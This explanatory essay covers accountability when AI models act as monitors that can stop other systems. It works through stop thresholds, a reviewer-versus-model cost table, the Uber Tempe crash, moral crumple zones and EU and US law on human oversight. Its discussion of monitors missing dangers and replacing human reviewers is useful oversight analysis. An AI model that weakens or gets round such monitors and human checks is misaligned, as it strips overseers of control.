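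In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Percy and d'Avila Garcez write in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) that sufficiently autonomous agents will need to be held accountable much as other users are, possibly through a pragmatic form of "personhood". They add that holding users accountable should not shift blame away from developers.

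Legal personhood for AI agents could let companies avoid paying for most of the harm their agents cause. A company might place a risky agent in a separate legal entity that holds $10,000. If the agent then caused $1 million of harm, the victims could recover only 1% of their losses. Lawmakers could require the entity to hold more money or buy insurance, but its owners or an insurer would then supply the money and want a say in how the agent behaved. People would therefore still be accountable for the agent, though less directly.

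A forum holding a model to account would also have to decide which copy or version was the actor. A company remains the same legal person when its staff change, but a developer can run a thousand copies of a model, update it overnight or retire it.

### Automatic stops outside AI

People have let machines stop important systems for decades. American stock exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls too far below its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the rest of the day. These "circuit breakers" halted the market on four days in March 2020, without anyone having to judge whether investors were panicking. The exchanges had set the thresholds in advance and the Securities and Exchange Commission had approved them, so the exchanges and the Commission can be asked to justify them.

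Nuclear reactors can also shut themselves down. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. As Elish recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the reactor shut down automatically and backup systems started within seconds. But a relief valve stuck open. Operators misread the situation and switched off pumps that the automatic system had started, and more than a third of the core melted.

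The automatic stop worked, but people then overrode another automatic protection. The core still needed cooling after the reaction stopped. Similarly, when an AI system stops, someone may need to look after whatever it was doing.

These examples show that a machine can have the authority to stop a system while people remain accountable, but they are only a partial precedent for AI models. Anyone can check in advance that trading will stop at a fall of 7%, and can argue for 5% instead. A model that judges whether an agent's behaviour looks dangerous has no rule that people can inspect in the same way, so the person accountable for it has to rely much more on tests of how often it stops the right things.

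### How likely harm must be before stopping

Suppose a system will cause harm with probability p if it keeps running. The harm would cost L, and a needless stop costs C. Letting the system run has an expected cost of pL. If stopping prevents the harm completely, it costs C only when no harm was coming, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Stopping is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

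p > C / (C + L)

If C is $10,000 and L is $1,000,000, the threshold is 10,000 / 1,010,000, or about 1%.

Most stops near this threshold will look like mistakes. If a monitor stops 100 runs that each have a 1% chance of causing harm, about 99 of the stops will be needless. Those 99 cost $990,000, and the remaining stop prevents a loss of $1,000,000. A manager who sees only the list of stops may conclude that the monitor is nearly always wrong and switch it off.

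The threshold for stopping depends heavily on whose losses count. If the company counts only its own $100,000 loss, it will wait until the chance of harm reaches about 9%. If it also counts $10 million of harm to customers, it should stop at 0.1%. The agent with its own legal personality could lose only its $10,000 in assets, so its threshold would be 50% if it considered only its own losses.

If the stop comes so late that it prevents only half of the harm, its benefit is halved and the threshold rises to about 2%.

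A model can estimate p, and people can test its estimates against what happens. Choosing C and L also requires value judgements. For example, a hospital has to decide how many delayed scans it will accept to prevent one injury. Someone with the authority to make that choice should record both figures before the system starts, and a forum can then ask her to justify them. If nobody chooses them, the monitor will still stop the system at some level of risk, even though nobody has decided that this level is acceptable.

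### Permission to stop and permission to continue

Letting a model stop a system is less risky than also letting it decide whether the system may continue. If the model can only stop the system, the existing checks remain, and a person may still catch a danger the model misses. If the model's approval replaces the person's, the system keeps running despite any danger the model misses.

Suppose a company's agents attempt 10,000 tasks a year, ten of which would each cause $1 million of harm. A reviewer catches 60% of the harmful tasks. A model catches 50% but also stops ten harmless tasks, which costs $10,000 each time. This example assumes that the reviewer and the model miss tasks independently of each other, and it ignores the reviewer's salary and the cost of any harmless tasks she stops.

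| Arrangement | Harmful tasks that go ahead | Needless stops by the model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer alone | 4 | 0 | $4.0 million |
| The reviewer, plus a model that may only stop tasks | 2 | 10 | $2.1 million |
| The same, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% | 4 | 10 | $4.1 million |
| The model alone | 5 | 10 | $5.1 million |

The same model saves $1.9 million as an extra check but loses $1.1 million as a replacement for the reviewer. The extra check has no value, however, if it makes the reviewer careless enough, which is a real possibility given automation bias.

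The comparison also depends on the reviewer being good. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did, so letting it decide alone would have added little risk. A company in that position has a good reason to let the model approve actions, but someone must still be accountable for that choice.

Stopping a system can be dangerous. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control. Elish describes how they failed to recover from a stall. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. A model should be free to stop a system only if the system has a safe state to stop in. Restarting a system means permitting it to run again, so a company that gives the model only the power to stop should leave the restart to a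 person.

### The responsibility gap

Keeping a person accountable creates the opposite danger, that she will have to answer for something she couldn't control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that holding people responsible for the actions of certain learning machines is unjust, because nobody has enough control over what those machines do.

In Matthias's example, someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible, because he knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues that a machine that keeps learning after it is sold fits neither case. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The operator didn't choose this behaviour, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it.

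Matthias argues that adding a human supervisor is not a general solution, because supervision is impossible when a machine works too fast or has information the supervisor lacks. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas, which is needed only because no senior pathologist is available there to check every diagnosis.

Matthias's argument is strongest for single outcomes. The lift's maker can't foresee which executive will have to wait, but it can estimate how often someone will, and decide whether to sell the lift and whether to add a limit on waiting times. He dismisses such statistics because they can't guarantee that a particular error won't happen, but choosing a stopping threshold requires only a probability. A company that knows roughly how often its agents do harm has enough control to be held accountable for running them, even if it can't predict the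 next failure.

In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This obstacle differs from the one in his original paper, because a forum may know who is in control and still be too weak to impose consequences.

### Moral crumple zones

When nobody seems to be in control, the blame may fall on whoever was nearest. Elish, an anthropologist, calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

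Three Mile Island is one of Elish's main examples. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from misleading readings. Managers had also known about clogged filters for weeks and kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator and leaves out the people who designed the room or ran the plant.

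Elish's evidence consists of a few well-known accidents and how the press covered them, so it doesn't show how often operators take the blame. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The lawsuits and press coverage focused on the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the fault before the public heard about it. Elish expects operators to take the blame more often when an accident becomes news at once.

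AI creates new jobs in which people are responsible for outcomes they have little influence over. Percy and d'Avila Garcez imagine a therapist who supervises several chatbots and must step in whenever one produces an output from a list of warning signs. She would be responsible for every conversation but have little influence over what led to the warning sign.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over if the system failed.

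The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, or about 113 metres away at its speed of 45 miles per hour. The software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the crash, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

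Uber had made Vasquez responsible for emergency braking. Its developers had disabled the self-driving system's emergency steering and braking because these functions behaved erratically, according to *Blind Spot*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. In effect, Uber had decided that avoiding needless braking mattered more than the harm the braking might prevent. That decision might have been defensible with a reliable backup. But the system alerted Vasquez only about 0.2 seconds before the impact, so she could have prevented the crash only by watching the road herself.

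Uber had also weakened that backup. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier the company had cut the number of safety drivers in each test car to one, while its competitor Cruise used two. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez therefore had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. But the agency called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber should have planned for.

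The legal consequences were much less evenly divided. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023)). Authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone and she had been looking at a messaging program Uber employees used for work.

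Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone fits Vasquez's sentence better than it fits the NTSB investigation. Only Vasquez was prosecuted, but the NTSB questioned Uber and criticised it in detail, and the company changed its system. The agency's job, however, is to find causes, not to assign blame, and the law bars the use of its report in civil claims for damages.

### Meaningful human control

Matthias assumes that a responsible person needs control over what the machine does. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven reply, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), that she can have such control without operating the machine or watching each decision. They set two conditions for this control, tracking and tracing.

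Tracking means the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people concerned and to the relevant facts around it. A car that slows for pedestrians at crossings but can't recognise them elsewhere fails this condition, even with someone at the wheel. Tracing means the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person involved in designing or using it who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

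A named official could be accountable for a model that stops other systems if she chose the level of risk at which it stops them and knew how often it misses dangers. She would be accountable for that policy, which she controls, and not for individual stops that happen too fast for her to judge.

The conditions are hard to apply, partly because they set no minimum for how well a system must respond to the relevant facts. A company could also satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming a more senior person who has read a summary of the test results but has no power to change the threshold or withdraw the model. That person would be another moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not prevent.

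### What the EU AI Act requires

Under EU law, a model cannot be the sole overseer of a high-risk AI system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that "natural persons" (human beings) can oversee them effectively and interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

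Neither article forbids automatic stops. A hospital could let a model halt its diagnostic system, as long as a qualified person could also halt it. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. They usually don't cover ordinary coding agents, so a company may let a model approve the commands those agents run.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. But awareness may achieve little, since even the doctors trained in AI did worse when GPT-4o's advice contained errors. Johann Laux warned on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that a company could hand its overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and treat the instruction requirement as met. The company would have to test her afterwards to learn whether the instructions worked, which Laux acknowledged is slow and expensive.

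These duties don't apply yet. Laux said the EU wanted to delay them because the technical standards were not ready. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

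### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European rule that already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

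A second model can't provide human intervention, because a decision by two models is still solely automated. A person who approves every decision without judging it may not provide it either. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly practical view in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts, and lenders made the final decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. An organisation therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else.

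Article 22 can also apply when a model stops something. If a model freezes a customer's bank account because a payment looks fraudulent, the customer may be unable to pay her rent, and she may have a right to have a person review the decision. No one's legal position changes when a model halts an agent that is tidying a company's files.

### Negligence law in the United States

A model would more easily qualify as an overseer under American negligence law, because the test is whether a company took reasonable care. Courts often use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss.

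Suppose a monitoring model costs $50,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a $1 million loss from 10% to 2%. It prevents $80,000 of expected harm a year, more than it costs, so leaving it out would be negligent under the formula. Adding a human reviewer costs another $100,000 a year and reduces the chance from 2% to 1%, which prevents only $10,000 of expected harm, so leaving her out would not be negligent. This conclusion depends on measuring how much harm the model and the reviewer each prevent, which companies rarely do.

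In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues that the formula currently gives courts little guidance on AI. Htin points out that a doctor can't verify a pattern in a scan that human eyes can't see. Courts may then judge by hindsight and assume that someone must have been careless because an accident happened. The operator becomes a "liability sponge", and Htin sees Vasquez as an example.

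He proposes replacing this vague burden with specific duties. Companies that use AI would have to design the work around what people can do, for instance by having a judge write down her reasoning before she sees a risk score, and would have to train staff for the system's failures. Developers would have to show that they had followed a recognised safety standard, and courts would presume them negligent if they couldn't explain a harm or prove compliance. Both groups would have to monitor the system in use and report failures.

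This would move liability towards the companies that have the most control. But following a standard doesn't prove that the oversight works, and neither do Laux's two sheets of paper.

Htin's proposal is not current law, and it leaves open whether a model could do the overseeing. Some lawmakers want to rule that out for the most dangerous uses. Htin cites a California bill, SB 833, that would require real-time monitoring and human approval before an AI system acts in critical infrastructure. Under such a rule, a power company could still let a model block a command to shut down part of the grid, but a person would have to approve the command before it went ahead.
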